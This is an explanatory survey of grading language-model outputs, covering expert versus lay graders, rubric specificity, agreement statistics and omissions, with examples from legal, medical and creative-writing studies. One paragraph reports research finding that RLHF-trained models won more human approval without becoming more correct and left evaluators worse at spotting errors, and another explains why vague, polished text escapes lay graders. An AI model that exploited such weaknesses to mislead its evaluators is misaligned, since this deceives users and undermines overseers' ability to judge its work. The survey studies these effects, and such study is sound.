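# Grader expertise and rubric specificity in evaluating language model outputs

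## How written work is graded: graders, criteria and scores

Language models now draft memos, legal briefs, lesson plans and clinical notes, and people who build, buy or study the models grade these drafts to learn how good they are. A grader, who may be a person or a language model, reads the text and assigns a score. A *domain expert* is a grader with professional training or experience in the subject of the text. A *lay grader* lacks that background and often comes from an online recruitment site. A *model grader* is a language model that scores the output of people or of other models. Most graders work from a *rubric*, which is the set of written criteria they are told to apply, along with any weights and scale.

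The score therefore depends on what the grader knows and how the criteria are worded, as well as on the text. So does any *measured gain*, the difference in average score between work done with a model and work done without it.

### Writing without an answer key

Professional writing can't be graded against an answer key, as a multiple-choice test can, or by running tests, as a computer program can. *DOLOMITES* (Malaviya, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes 519 writing tasks collected from 266 experts in 25 fields, including a legal opinion, a protocol for a toxicity test and a physical therapist's plan of care. A separate panel of experts estimated that about 61% of the tasks would take an expert between an hour and a week. Each task follows a loose template, but two competent lawyers working from the same template and facts will write different opinions, and both may be good.

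A reference answer is an old substitute for an answer key. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases a text shares with an expert's answer. In *EuroExec*, a benchmark of European business questions from the company Sovrano AI, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) tested both metrics on 32 questions. The correlation with experts' scores for single answers was 0.27 for BLEU and 0.37 for ROUGE, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. BLEU ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 first among six models, while the experts ranked it third. Malaviya and colleagues had already noted that conventional metrics are not designed to capture expert knowledge.

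Real-world results are also a poor answer key. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench* that a strong legal brief may lose because the facts are bad or the judge is unsympathetic, and a weak one may win because the law clearly favours its side. The work has to be judged against a professional standard instead. Arnal and colleagues describe such tasks as having no single perfect answer, though practitioners can recognise work that is up to standard. A grader has to make that judgement, with a rubric as a guide.

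### Two memos

In an invented example, a manufacturer asks for a memo on whether to renew its $400,000 supply contract. The new terms include a 6% price rise. The contract has a 30 June deadline for giving notice and an exclusivity clause, which restricts whom a party may deal with.

Memo G is polished. It advises the manufacturer to review the terms carefully and consult counsel before deciding. Memo S is plainer. It gives the 30 June deadline, calculates that 6% of $400,000 is $24,000, and recommends giving notice, but it omits the exclusivity clause.

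Memo G contains no false statements, but it also contains nothing specific to this contract. It is an example of *unspecific output*, which is plausible and well written but would fit many other cases equally well, such as a lease or a software licence. Memo S is specific to this contract and would be useless for any other, but it omits a term that could affect the whole decision. A grader could rank either memo first, depending on the criteria.

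### Three ways to reach a score

In the simplest procedure, the grader reads Memo S and gives it one overall score, on a scale such as 1 to 10. The grader decides privately how much the missing clause should count against the correct deadline.

With a checklist, the grader gives a separate verdict on each criterion, and a formula turns the verdicts into a score. In *Prosa* (2026), an evaluation of models on real user chats in Brazilian Portuguese, a model grader answers yes or no to every criterion, and the score is

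score = 100 × (criteria passed) / (all criteria)

with both counts pooled over every question in the benchmark, so that a question with ten criteria weighs twice as much as a question with five. In WildBench, an earlier benchmark that serves as the contrast there, the model grader also reads a checklist, but only as guidance, and then returns a single number from 1 to 10. A list of criteria in the instructions is thus no guarantee of a checklist procedure. It depends on what the grader has to hand in.

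*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, sorts them by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric yields a single judgment, an analytic rubric yields a score on each of several dimensions, such as reasoning and clarity, and an atomic rubric breaks quality down into yes-or-no propositions. Rubrics used in practice don't always fit these categories neatly. Arnal and colleagues' experts could mark a checklist item as hit, partial or miss, with half credit for a partial, and the legal rubrics that Yang and colleagues used subtract points for invented facts and irrelevant material.

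In *pairwise comparison*, the grader sees both memos and picks the better one instead of scoring each on a scale. A statistical model can estimate each text's strength from many such choices. In the Bradley–Terry model, which Yang and colleagues use, a text of strength *a* beats a text of strength *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). The reasoning goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people tell two stimuli apart more reliably than they put a value on one alone. Comparison was also faster for the practising lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues, who took a median of 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score. But a preference for Memo S over Memo G comes without a reason, and it does not show whether Memo S is good enough for the manufacturer to act on.

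Even when the same person uses all the procedures, the results differ somewhat. Arnal and colleagues had 47 business experts evaluate six models' answers to 413 questions. Each expert scored an answer from 1 to 5 on five attributes, went through a checklist for that question, and then ranked all the answers by preference. The study compared these rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. An expert's stated ranking had a tau of 0.77 with the ranking implied by the same expert's attribute scores and 0.67 with the ranking implied by the checklist. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.67 means that the two rankings agree on about five in six pairs of answers.

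### General and task-specific criteria

Any grading procedure can use general or task-specific criteria. *General criteria*, such as clarity, completeness and good organisation, could apply to almost any text. *Task-specific criteria* specify what a good answer to a particular task must contain or avoid.

In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) contrast two kinds of criteria for grading medical answers. A general criterion might read "include all relevant clinical facts", while an instance-specific one, written for a particular question, might read "include guidance on acetaminophen dosage for the user's weight of 50kg". A grader using the general criterion must already know which facts are relevant and notice when one is missing, whereas a grader using the instance-specific one knows what to look for. They say the instance-specific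 criterion specifies exactly what to do, which is slightly generous because it doesn't state the correct dose, so a lay grader could mark it as met by an answer with the wrong number.

Most criteria lie somewhere between these poles. For the renewal memo, a rubric author could write any of the following:

- The memo is complete.
- The memo covers the contract's key dates.
- The memo gives the deadline for notice.
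- The memo gives 30 June as the deadline for notice.

Each step down the list moves knowledge from the grader to the rubric, and anyone who can read can apply the criterion as written in the last line. Experts have to supply that knowledge, and Skalnes and colleagues note that the effort grows with the number of examples, since every task needs its own list of criteria. Yang and colleagues raise the concern that a rubric limits attention to what its author foresaw. If the renewal rubric omitted exclusivity, Memo S would lose no points for missing it.

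A rubric's specificity is independent of the grading procedure, and a checklist is easily mistaken for a specific rubric because it looks exact. Arnal and colleagues drafted a question about which European country a software company should enter, but rejected it because a model's answers met its five criteria 96% of the time, as scored by a model grader. Most of these criteria would suit nearly any business decision: avoid unsupported facts, judge all options by a consistent standard, and keep the recommendation in line with the constraints. The only criterion the answers sometimes missed was the one containing a figure, a €55 million cap on investment.

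The paper also includes one of the model's memos with its grades. The chief executive of a German grocery chain wants a one-page recommendation to the supervisory board on three growth plans, and the memo favours investing in Germany first, with a small trial in Italy. Two experts graded it on five attributes, which are the same for every question, and on an eight-item checklist written for this one. On the attributes, one expert gave 5, 2, 5, 5 and 4, an average of 4.2, and the other gave 3, 1, 2, 2 and 1, an average of 1.8. On the checklist they awarded 2 points and 1.5. The first expert thus judged the memo good but weakly reasoned and the second judged it poor, yet both found at least three quarters of the required content missing. This is only one memo, and the experts may have credited different items to reach their similar totals. The checklist may also require too much for one page,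 since it includes a comparison of labour costs with and without entry into Italy and a discussion of the political risk of job cuts.

### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how consistently repeated gradings, or different graders, give the same result. *Validity* is how well the score reflects the quality it is meant to measure. Two graders who both reward length will agree closely, and their scores will be a reliable measure of length. More generally, Yang and colleagues point out that high agreement may come from surface cues only loosely connected to quality.

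Statisticians distinguish agreement from reliability. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025), agreement is how close two assessments are, and reliability is how well an assessment tells one patient from another. Work on graded text tends to call both reliability.

For numerical scores, researchers often report a correlation between graders. Over all the answers that two experts graded for Arnal and colleagues, the correlation was 0.29 for the attribute scores and 0.52 for the checklist. As with the grocery memo, experts agreed more on named content than on general attributes, though neither correlation is high. A correlation also does not measure differences in severity, since a grader who always scores two points below a colleague correlates with that colleague perfectly. Averages are steadier than single grades. The ten harshest and the ten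 most lenient experts ranked the six models in nearly the same order, and only the top two were hard to separate in the harshest group's scores.

For choices between categories, such as pass or fail, the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa. Raw agreement flatters graders, because some of it is luck. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders make a series of two-way choices and agree on 70% of them. Two people who toss fair coins would agree half the time (0.5 × 0.5 for two heads, and the same again for two tails), so chance agreement is 50% and

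κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes kappa as the proportion of agreement after chance agreement is excluded. Vanbelle and colleagues find it more intuitive to think in terms of disagreement. The graders here disagree on 30% of the choices, which is 60% of the 50% disagreement expected from coin flips, so kappa is again 1 − 0.60 = 0.40.

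The fair coin is a simplification. Cohen's version calculates chance agreement from how often each grader passes a memo, so a percentage of agreement means little without those rates. Suppose both graders pass 80% of memos. By chance, they would both pass a memo 64% of the time and both fail it 4% of the time, so chance agreement is 68%. The same 70% observed agreement then gives a kappa of about 0.06.

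Many papers also describe the number in words. On the scale of Landis and Koch, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how far observers agree about shoulder fractures, uses these labels but says they are arbitrary. The invented graders above are at the top of the "fair" range. Real lawyers agreed slightly less in the study by Yang and colleagues, where a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers on the same comparison in 66.2% of cases. That would be about 0.32 with chance at 50%. The lawyers generally saw different versions of the texts, so differences in taste don't explain all of their disagreement.

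Validity is harder to quantify because it requires a measure of quality independent of the grading. Yang and colleagues argue that no such measure exists for work like theirs, since each grading procedure defines quality in its own way. They therefore created differences in quality by prompting Claude Opus 4.6 to carry out 30 legal tasks at three levels (excellent, good and intermediate), then checked which procedure led 51 lawyers to reproduce that order. In pairwise comparisons, the lawyers preferred the higher level 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores favoured it 54.2% of the time, barely better than chance.

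The apparent advantage of comparison may partly reflect length, because the better texts were also longer. The researchers asked lawyers to make 300 further comparisons after rewriting the weaker texts to reverse which one was longer, and they estimate that about 66% of the preference advantage above chance went with length. They point out that length and quality may go together in law, because treating edge cases carefully takes words. The test may also have been unfair to the rubrics, which listed specific points to check for each task, while the prompts varied broad qualities such as depth and nuance. About three quarters of the comparisons on single criteria ended in a tie. A rubric can accurately record whether a memo contains the right deadline without capturing that another memo is better reasoned.

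## What graders without domain knowledge can and cannot check

A lay grader reading the two renewal memos has the text, perhaps the contract, and an educated person's general knowledge. Anyone can confirm the arithmetic behind Memo S's figure of $24,000 for the cost of the price rise. A grader who has the contract can also check the 30 June deadline against the relevant clause. But the grader can't judge the recommendation to give notice without knowing what other suppliers charge, how this one is likely to respond and how courts read such clauses, and neither the memos nor the contract contains that information.

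A single sentence can contain some claims that a lay grader can check and others that require domain knowledge. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders et al., 2024) includes two answers, one from a language model and one from a lawyer, to a question about a neighbour whose builder seems about to knock down a house without permission. The model answered that this is illegal under section 196 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, which it described as a ban on such demolition in conservation areas. A careful lay reader can notice that the question doesn't mention a conservation area and that the lawyer cites section 57 instead, but can't tell from the text alone which section applies.

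A grader without domain knowledge can miss a contradiction even when both conflicting claims are in view. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a study of how researchers judge a system that answers questions about scholarly papers, one expert caught an answer that failed to recognize that two states were mutually exclusive. The answer would have looked consistent to anyone who didn't know this.

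Other errors look technical but take no expertise to catch once the grader has the source. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three commercial AI scribes, programs that draft clinical notes from consultations. Two of the three recorded physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. Anyone who knew the consultation was by telephone would see the problem, while a physician with only the note might not. What a lay grader can check therefore depends partly on which documents the organisers supply.

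### Omissions

Memo S would still lack the exclusivity clause even if every sentence in it were accurate. A grader can check the statements in a memo, but Fox and colleagues observe that an omission "leaves no text to point at". To notice one, the grader must already know what the memo should contain, and teaching this is a large part of professional training. Omissions are common, at least in clinical notes. In three published audits that Fox and colleagues cite, they made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors in scribes' notes.

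A lay grader who has the contract can look for omissions in the memo by going through the contract clause by clause and checking whether the memo covers each one. The grader then only has to check whether specific items are present, rather than answer the open question of whether anything is missing. Fox and colleagues found that the same change in procedure restored some of model graders' ability to detect omissions, which was otherwise near chance.

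A lay grader using the method would find that the memo leaves out the exclusivity clause, but would also find every other missing clause, most of which were rightly left out. Picking the omission that matters takes judgement, and even professionals disagree. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 candidate omissions that a program had found in 25 summaries of hospital stays. At least one clinician considered 141 of them clinically meaningful, but both did so for only 71. The method also can't reveal that the memo omits something the source doesn't contain, such as a rule of law that limits exclusivity clauses.

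It is less clear that people in general find omissions harder to catch than errors. Fox and colleagues cite a separate experiment with planted faults, in which reviewing physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. They suggest that the gap they measured is characteristic of machine judges. But physicians know what a clinical note should contain, so the experiment is weak evidence about readers without that knowledge.

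### Why unspecific text is hard to mark down

A grader who hunts for errors in Memo G will find none, because it makes no claim about this contract that could be wrong.

The more specific claims a memo makes, the more likely it is to contain an error. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a memo with ten will contain at least one error about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), while a memo with none avoids this risk. An expert can give credit for the correct details and weigh them against the occasional mistake. A lay grader often can't confirm the correct details, so they earn the memo little credit, but any error the grader notices will lower its score.

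*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) includes a patient's question about whether lung reduction surgery will fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor begins with "No" and explains that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, that the treatment is a drainage tube between the ribs, and that lung reduction is an elective procedure for something else. The language model's reply is that the surgery may help but isn't guaranteed to. The doctor's reply contains several claims that another doctor could dispute, while the model's contains almost none and doesn't tell the patient that this is the wrong operation.

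Memo G's vagueness only partly protects it, because a lay grader can see that it lacks specifics. The memo would serve equally well for some other contract, and noticing this takes no legal knowledge. But the grader has to think to check, and an instruction to rate clarity and organisation doesn't prompt them to.

A grader who cannot check specific details may penalize invented details about as little as missing ones. If Memo S had wrongly given the deadline as 30 July, a lay grader without the contract would have found it just as helpful. A vague answer probably benefits most from a half-informed grader, who has the contract and will catch a wrong date but won't notice that the answer leaves out the exclusivity clause.

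### What readers use instead

A grader without domain knowledge still has to enter a score, and can judge fluency, length, confidence and layout without knowing the subject. These are reasonable cues in human writing, since people who know a subject often write about it more fluently and at greater length. But language models write fluently whether or not the content is right. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that people who consult chatbots about their health can't tell from confident prose that anything has gone wrong. Their paper is a perspective and reports no experiment, but others have tested parts of the claim.

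*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) comes closest to separating style from substance, though the models it tested are now obsolete. The researchers trained small open models on ChatGPT's outputs, then had about 70 crowd workers compare these models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the imitators had learned ChatGPT's style and little of its knowledge, since training on this broad collection of outputs brought no improvement over the base model on benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving.

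One pair of answers in the paper, on two machine-learning algorithms, shows why the crowd's task was difficult. Both answers open with an overview, list differences and end with a summary. Gudibande and colleagues mark ChatGPT's answer as mostly correct and the imitator's as completely inaccurate, but nothing in the layout distinguishes them. Still, the 70% is not an error rate, because the crowd saw different questions from those in the benchmarks, and the imitators' answers to some everyday prompts may have been as good as ChatGPT's.

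Training models on people's approval rewards whatever wins approval, including these cues. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method. Approval rose by 6.0% to 14.3% across three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. Human evaluators also became worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. On question answering, their error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2% in one set-up and from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than chance, in another. On programming, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

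Schneiders and colleagues ran three experiments on legal advice with 288 lay people living in the UK. In the first, participants who didn't know the source were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's, and the second repeated the result. In the third, participants could tell the two apart better than chance. The researchers discuss language complexity as a possible reason for the preference. The experiments didn't test whether participants could detect errors, and preferring the model's advice was a mistake only where that advice was worse.

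Shekar and colleagues address that question more directly because they had four physicians grade the model's answers first. The physicians assessed 150 answers to questions from a telemedicine site, and 44% fell into a low-accuracy group. Lay participants who didn't know the source rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as doctors' answers, and reported a high tendency to follow the advice in them.

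Length can't explain the result, because answers averaged between 40 and 47 words whether a doctor or the model wrote them. Tone and readability scores didn't differ significantly either, but participants said they understood the model's answers better (about 4.5 on a five-point scale, against 4.3 for the doctors'). Tidiness may have helped the model, since several of the doctors' answers in the paper contain typing errors and broken sentences.

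The paper's title slightly overstates the finding. An answer counted as low-accuracy if most of the physicians marked it "maybe" or worse, so the low-accuracy group includes doubtful answers as well as wrong ones. Participants also rated the high-accuracy answers above the doctors' answers, which hints that they could detect accuracy to some extent.

### Planted errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) deliberately included faults in the answers to be graded. They had GPT-4, then a leading model, answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, varying the number of factual errors, the quality of the English and the length (about 100 words or about 50), and they edited by hand any answers that did not follow the instructions. Graders compared answers in pairs and could declare a tie. The crowd graders were 377 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The 20 "expert" graders held at least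 a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so they were well-educated readers but not domain experts.

The results are Elo ratings, a system from chess in which every player here starts near 1000 and the gap between two players predicts who will win:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

When asked about accuracy alone, the crowd rated short correct answers 963 and short answers with several major factual errors 955. By the formula, this 8-point gap means the correct answer would win about 51% of the time.

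Graders also made a single overall choice. These are the ratings for four of the twelve kinds of answer:

| Answer | Crowd | Master's graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

Crowd graders scored a long answer with several major errors above a short correct one. Halving an answer's length lowered its score by 121 points if it was correct and 88 if it had errors, while the errors lowered the score by only 66 points in a long answer and 33 in a short one. The graduates penalized errors more than brevity. Errors lowered the score by 270 points in a long answer and 197 in a short one, while halving the length lowered it by 133 points if the answer was correct and 60 if it had errors.

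The workers quite consistently rated long answers differently from short ones, which carelessness alone wouldn't produce. Without that evidence, a near-tie could simply mean that they weren't paying attention, because careless clicking would push every rating towards 1000.

Wu and Aji chose questions that the general public could understand and answer, so the crowd did not need specialist knowledge to check the answers. One answer with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The crowd evidently failed to check even things it could have checked, and a lay grader's score on a professional text will reflect lack of effort as well as lack of knowledge.

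The better-educated graders also favored longer answers when rating helpfulness alone. They put the long correct answer 229 points above the short one, compared with 62 points for the crowd. When judges made a single overall choice, however, Wu and Aji found that the graduates showed the least bias towards longer text and GPT-4, used as a grader, showed the most. The graduates' ratings are less precise because they come from 200 comparisons out of a pool of 5,280.

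### When the grader lacks the standard

Sometimes a lay grader has every relevant fact and still can't apply the criterion as an expert would. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had experts and crowd workers annotate 200 conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and the other offers support. The crowd workers could read the whole conversation, but they lacked training in how to distinguish acknowledging someone's feelings from brushing them aside.

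In one conversation, the supporter writes, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts marked this as dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as something that happens to everybody. One of four crowd workers agreed. Of the other three, one thought it validated the person's emotions, one thought it encouraged them to say more, and one thought it demonstrated understanding.

Such readings were frequent. In 48% of the conversations that contained a response the experts judged dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding. No two experts ever disagreed in that way. However, if three workers (the median) judged each conversation independently, each would need to make this mistake only about one time in five to produce the 48% figure.

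The crowd also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay graders follow a rule like "it's the thought that counts" and reward the good intentions they perceive. Such a rule would favour any text that sounds kind. An hour's training did not bring one group of crowd workers up to the experts' level of agreement, and averaging the crowd's ratings didn't close the gap either.

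Some evidence favors the crowd. In one of the four sets of conversations, the people who had sought support also rated the responses, and the crowd's ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were on six of nine questions (a median weighted kappa of 0.33 against 0.11). Kumar and colleagues caution that both groups may have inflated their ratings out of politeness. Still, a lay grade is at least some evidence of whether a message meant to comfort a layperson does so, while it is not evidence of whether a contract memo gives the right deadline.

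### When polish stops being evidence

Readers could reasonably treat a polished text as a sign of knowledge as long as polish was expensive to produce. Economists call such a sign a signal. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model what happens to it when generative AI makes polish cheap. In their model a sender, such as a job applicant, writes a pitch of quality

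s = a + eₙ + G·e_g + ε

where *a* is effort, *eₙ* is the sender's expertise, *G* is 1 if AI is available and 0 if not, *e_g* is the boost that AI gives to this particular sender, and ε is chance. The evaluator sees *s*, knows whether AI was available, and tries to infer *eₙ*. On average, the squared error of that inference is

(1 − ρ²) × (variance of expertise)

where ρ is the correlation between expertise and the quality of the pitch. AI can therefore improve every pitch and still leave the evaluator worse informed, if it weakens that correlation.

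AI can narrow or widen the gap between an expert's pitch and a novice's, as an invented example shows. Without AI, the expert writes a pitch worth 8 points and the novice one worth 4. If AI adds 1 point for the expert and 4 for the novice, the pitches score 9 and 8, and an evaluator can hardly tell them apart. If it adds 4 for the expert and 1 for the novice, they score 12 and 5, and the gap widens. If AI adds nothing for the expert and 9 points for the novice, they score 8 and 13, and an evaluator who knows about this pattern would pick the weaker pitch as the expert's.

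In general, whether AI access reduces evaluators' mistakes depends on the covariance between a sender's expertise and the boost AI gives their pitch, which measures how far the two rise together. Mistakes fall only if this covariance is above a positive threshold or below a negative one. In the positive case, experts must gain more than novices by some margin. If the covariance is zero, the boost is uncorrelated with expertise, and its variation across senders only adds noise to the pitch.

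Cowgill and colleagues tested the model in 2023, using the version of ChatGPT available then. They recruited 343 senders, who wrote either applications for jobs in data science and management consulting or pitches for start-ups in retail and education. Each sender wrote for one field they had worked in and one they had not, first without ChatGPT and then with the option of using it to rewrite. The 801 evaluators had experience hiring or investing in the relevant field, and the researchers told them which pitches involved ChatGPT. Evaluators rated the pitches, nearly always eight each, and estimated the probability that each sender had real experience.

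These evaluators had domain knowledge, but they still found the task hard without ChatGPT. Over the whole experiment, they gave a probability above 60% to 36% of the pitches by experienced senders and to 32% of those by inexperienced ones. Their average squared error was 0.30 without ChatGPT. Half the senders were experienced, and answering "50%" every time would have given a lower error of 0.25. Domain knowledge helps a grader check what a pitch contains but does little to show what its writer knows.

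ChatGPT slightly worsened the evaluators' already poor judgement of the pitches. The average quality rating rose from 2.83 to 2.91 out of 5, and the variance of the ratings fell by about 9%, so the pitches were somewhat better and more alike. Screening errors rose by 4 to 9%, depending on the measure. The 9% figure comes from the logarithm of the squared error, while the plain squared error rose from 0.30 to 0.31, which was not a significant change. The evaluators discounted the better writing, since they put the average chance that a sender was experienced at 45% in both conditions. They also offered about $2 more per pitch for a background check or market research.

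The estimated covariance was slightly negative overall, so ChatGPT helped inexperienced senders a little more. It was positive among senders from non-English-speaking countries, where ChatGPT appears to have helped the evaluators. By the logarithmic measure, the evaluators' errors rose by roughly 19% for senders from English-speaking countries and fell by roughly 16% for the others. Cowgill and colleagues think that people who have worked in a field know its English vocabulary even when their general English is weak, and can use it to direct ChatGPT, while newcomers with equally weak English can't. The evidence for the improvement is mixed, though, because the difference between the two groups was not significant when the researchers measured the evaluators' uncertainty instead of their errors.

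## When experts and lay readers judge the same texts

When two kinds of grader read the same texts, a difference between their scores can't come from the texts. Kumar and colleagues' study of supportive messages used this design, and two recent experiments applied it to fiction.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes, most of which award a master of fine arts (MFA). The writers produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. Three language models from 2024, all since superseded, followed the same instructions: 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of the passage's content. The researchers paired each human passage with a model's, producing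 150 pairs.

The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 lay readers with college degrees. None knew which passage came from a model. To judge writing quality, they chose the better-written passage. To judge stylistic fidelity, they also saw the author's original and chose the closer imitation.

### What the odds ratios say

On writing quality, the odds ratio for the AI passages was 0.13 among the writers and 1.82 among the lay readers. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a reader who picks the AI passage 60% of the time has odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, of picking it. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another, and a value of 1 means no difference. Here it divides the odds of picking the AI passage by the odds of picking the human one. Since a reader must pick one or the other, if *p* is the share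 of choices that go to AI,

odds ratio = [p/(1 − p)] / [(1 − p)/p] = [p/(1 − p)]²

Converted to percentages, 0.13 means that the writers picked the AI passage about 27% of the time, and 1.82 means that the lay readers picked it about 57% of the time. The writers chose the human passage a little under three times as often as the AI one, so Chakrabarty and colleagues' description of a six- to eight-fold preference for human text is easy to misread. The lay readers' preference for AI text was modest, but it is consistent with a *New York Times* quiz that the paper cites, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI text.

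The writers also agreed with each other more than the lay readers did. On quality, kappa was 0.41 among the writers and 0.08, barely above chance, among the lay readers. The researchers required written reasons and excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, which makes carelessness a less likely explanation. They had expected lay readers' tastes to vary. Pay also differed, at $75 for ten quality comparisons for the writers and about $15 an hour for the lay readers, so training may not explain the whole gap.

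*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a companion study with the same 28 writers and writing task, and 131 lay judges, so it is not independent confirmation. Three writers or five lay judges voted on each pair, and the majority decided the result. The writers' majority preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs, and the lay majority did in 44.0%. Majority voting tends to exaggerate a preference, which is why 82.7% is higher than the 73% implied by the writers' individual choices.

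### How fine-tuning moved the experts

Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the complete works of 30 of the authors and fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's works. The writers now picked the AI passage for quality 58% of the time and the lay readers 70%. For stylistic fidelity, the figures were 74% and 80%. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that a majority of the writers favoured AI in 62.2% of pairs and a majority of the lay judges in 68.9%. The gap between the two groups was not statistically significant in their sample, but it was in the study with 516 readers.

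The writers thus disliked features of the earlier passages that training could remove, including clichés. Before fine-tuning, the more confidently a detection program identified a passage as AI-generated, the less often the writers chose it. The lay readers were much less sensitive to this. Cliché density accounted for about 16% of the link among the writers, leaving most of it unexplained. The experiment can't show whether the writers were responding to bad prose or recognised a machine's habits and marked passages down for that reason.

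Interviews with 21 of the writers suggest that experts can also fall back on the cues lay graders use. One writer, after learning that they had preferred AI passages, admitted to "looking primarily for just readability" and perhaps choosing the easier text over the more distinctive one. The writer said this in hindsight and had a reason to explain away an embarrassing choice, but someone grading passages in batches of ten could easily start judging mainly by readability.

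### What each group weighs

The judges had to explain their choices, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon compared the explanations. Lay judges often praised a passage because it flowed well or was easier to follow. Writers more often discussed the narrator's perspective, the imagery and the characters' motives, and they quoted particular lines. One lay judge objected to "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for very long sentences.

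Experts and lay readers sometimes noticed the same thing but valued it differently. In a pair of passages about a man called Kant, one expert, a writer, praised a passage for its idiosyncratic voice and internet slang, which suited the character. A lay judge also noticed the conversational voice, but had to reread the passage and preferred the other one because it was clearer.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, try to measure such differences. They collected five existing sets of ratings, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and calculated 17 features for each story, including sentence length, ease of reading, variety of topics and changes in emotional tone. They picture a reader's judgement as a weighted sum:

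U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₇x₁₇

where each *x* is the story's value on one feature and each *w* is the weight this reader gives it. Suppose, for example, that one story scores 9 for ease of reading and 3 for variety of themes, and another scores 4 and 8. A reader who weights the two features 0.8 and 0.2 gives the stories 7.8 and 4.8. A reader with the opposite weights gives them 4.2 and 7.2. They rank the stories in opposite orders, though neither has misread anything.

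The researchers trained a separate statistical model for each reader to predict which of two stories the reader had rated higher. They took the features that best predicted a reader's ratings to be the ones that mattered most to that reader. They then used an algorithm to sort the readers into two groups by these features, without using any information about who was an expert. One group was mostly lay readers, for whom sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading mattered most. The other was mostly critics and professional writers, for whom variety of themes, sentence rhythm and emotional tone mattered more. Literature students appeared in both groups.

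This fits the judges' explanations, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because experts and lay readers didn't rate the same stories in any of the five collections. In one, business students rated film synopses by ordinary writers and a small language model, and preferred the AI text 58% of the time. In another, experts rated stories that Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?*, had assembled from *The New Yorker* and from models of that time, and preferred the AI text 2% of the time. The human and AI stories in this second collection differed in emotional tone, among other features, so an expert who preferred the *New Yorker* stories for another reason, such as better plots, would still seem to care about tone. Marco and colleagues claim only an association between types of reader and features.

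### Graders with some training

Professional writers are expensive to hire as graders, so creativity researchers have looked for substitutes. In *Beyond New and Appropriate*, Kaufman and Baer (2012) review the use of *quasi-experts* and suggest them as a possible compromise. Quasi-experts have more experience in a field than novices but lack an expert's standing.

*Furious Activity vs. Understanding* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2013) tested the idea on 205 short stories by college students. Graders rated each story's creativity from 1 to 10. The table shows how closely each group's average ratings correlated with those of ten professional writers.

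| Graders | Correlation with professional writers |
|---|---|
| 12 students of creativity research | 0.91 |
| 9 working English teachers | 0.86 |
| 10 trainee primary teachers | 0.80 |
| 10 trainee English teachers | 0.77 |
| 106 novices | 0.72 |
| 10 novices (average of 100 random samples) | 0.56 |

Ten partly trained people were therefore better substitutes for the professionals than ten novices, and somewhat better than all 106. Small groups of novices were also inconsistent with each other, with panels of ten averaging a reliability of 0.53. An earlier analysis of the same ratings found that all 106 novices were needed to match the ten professionals.

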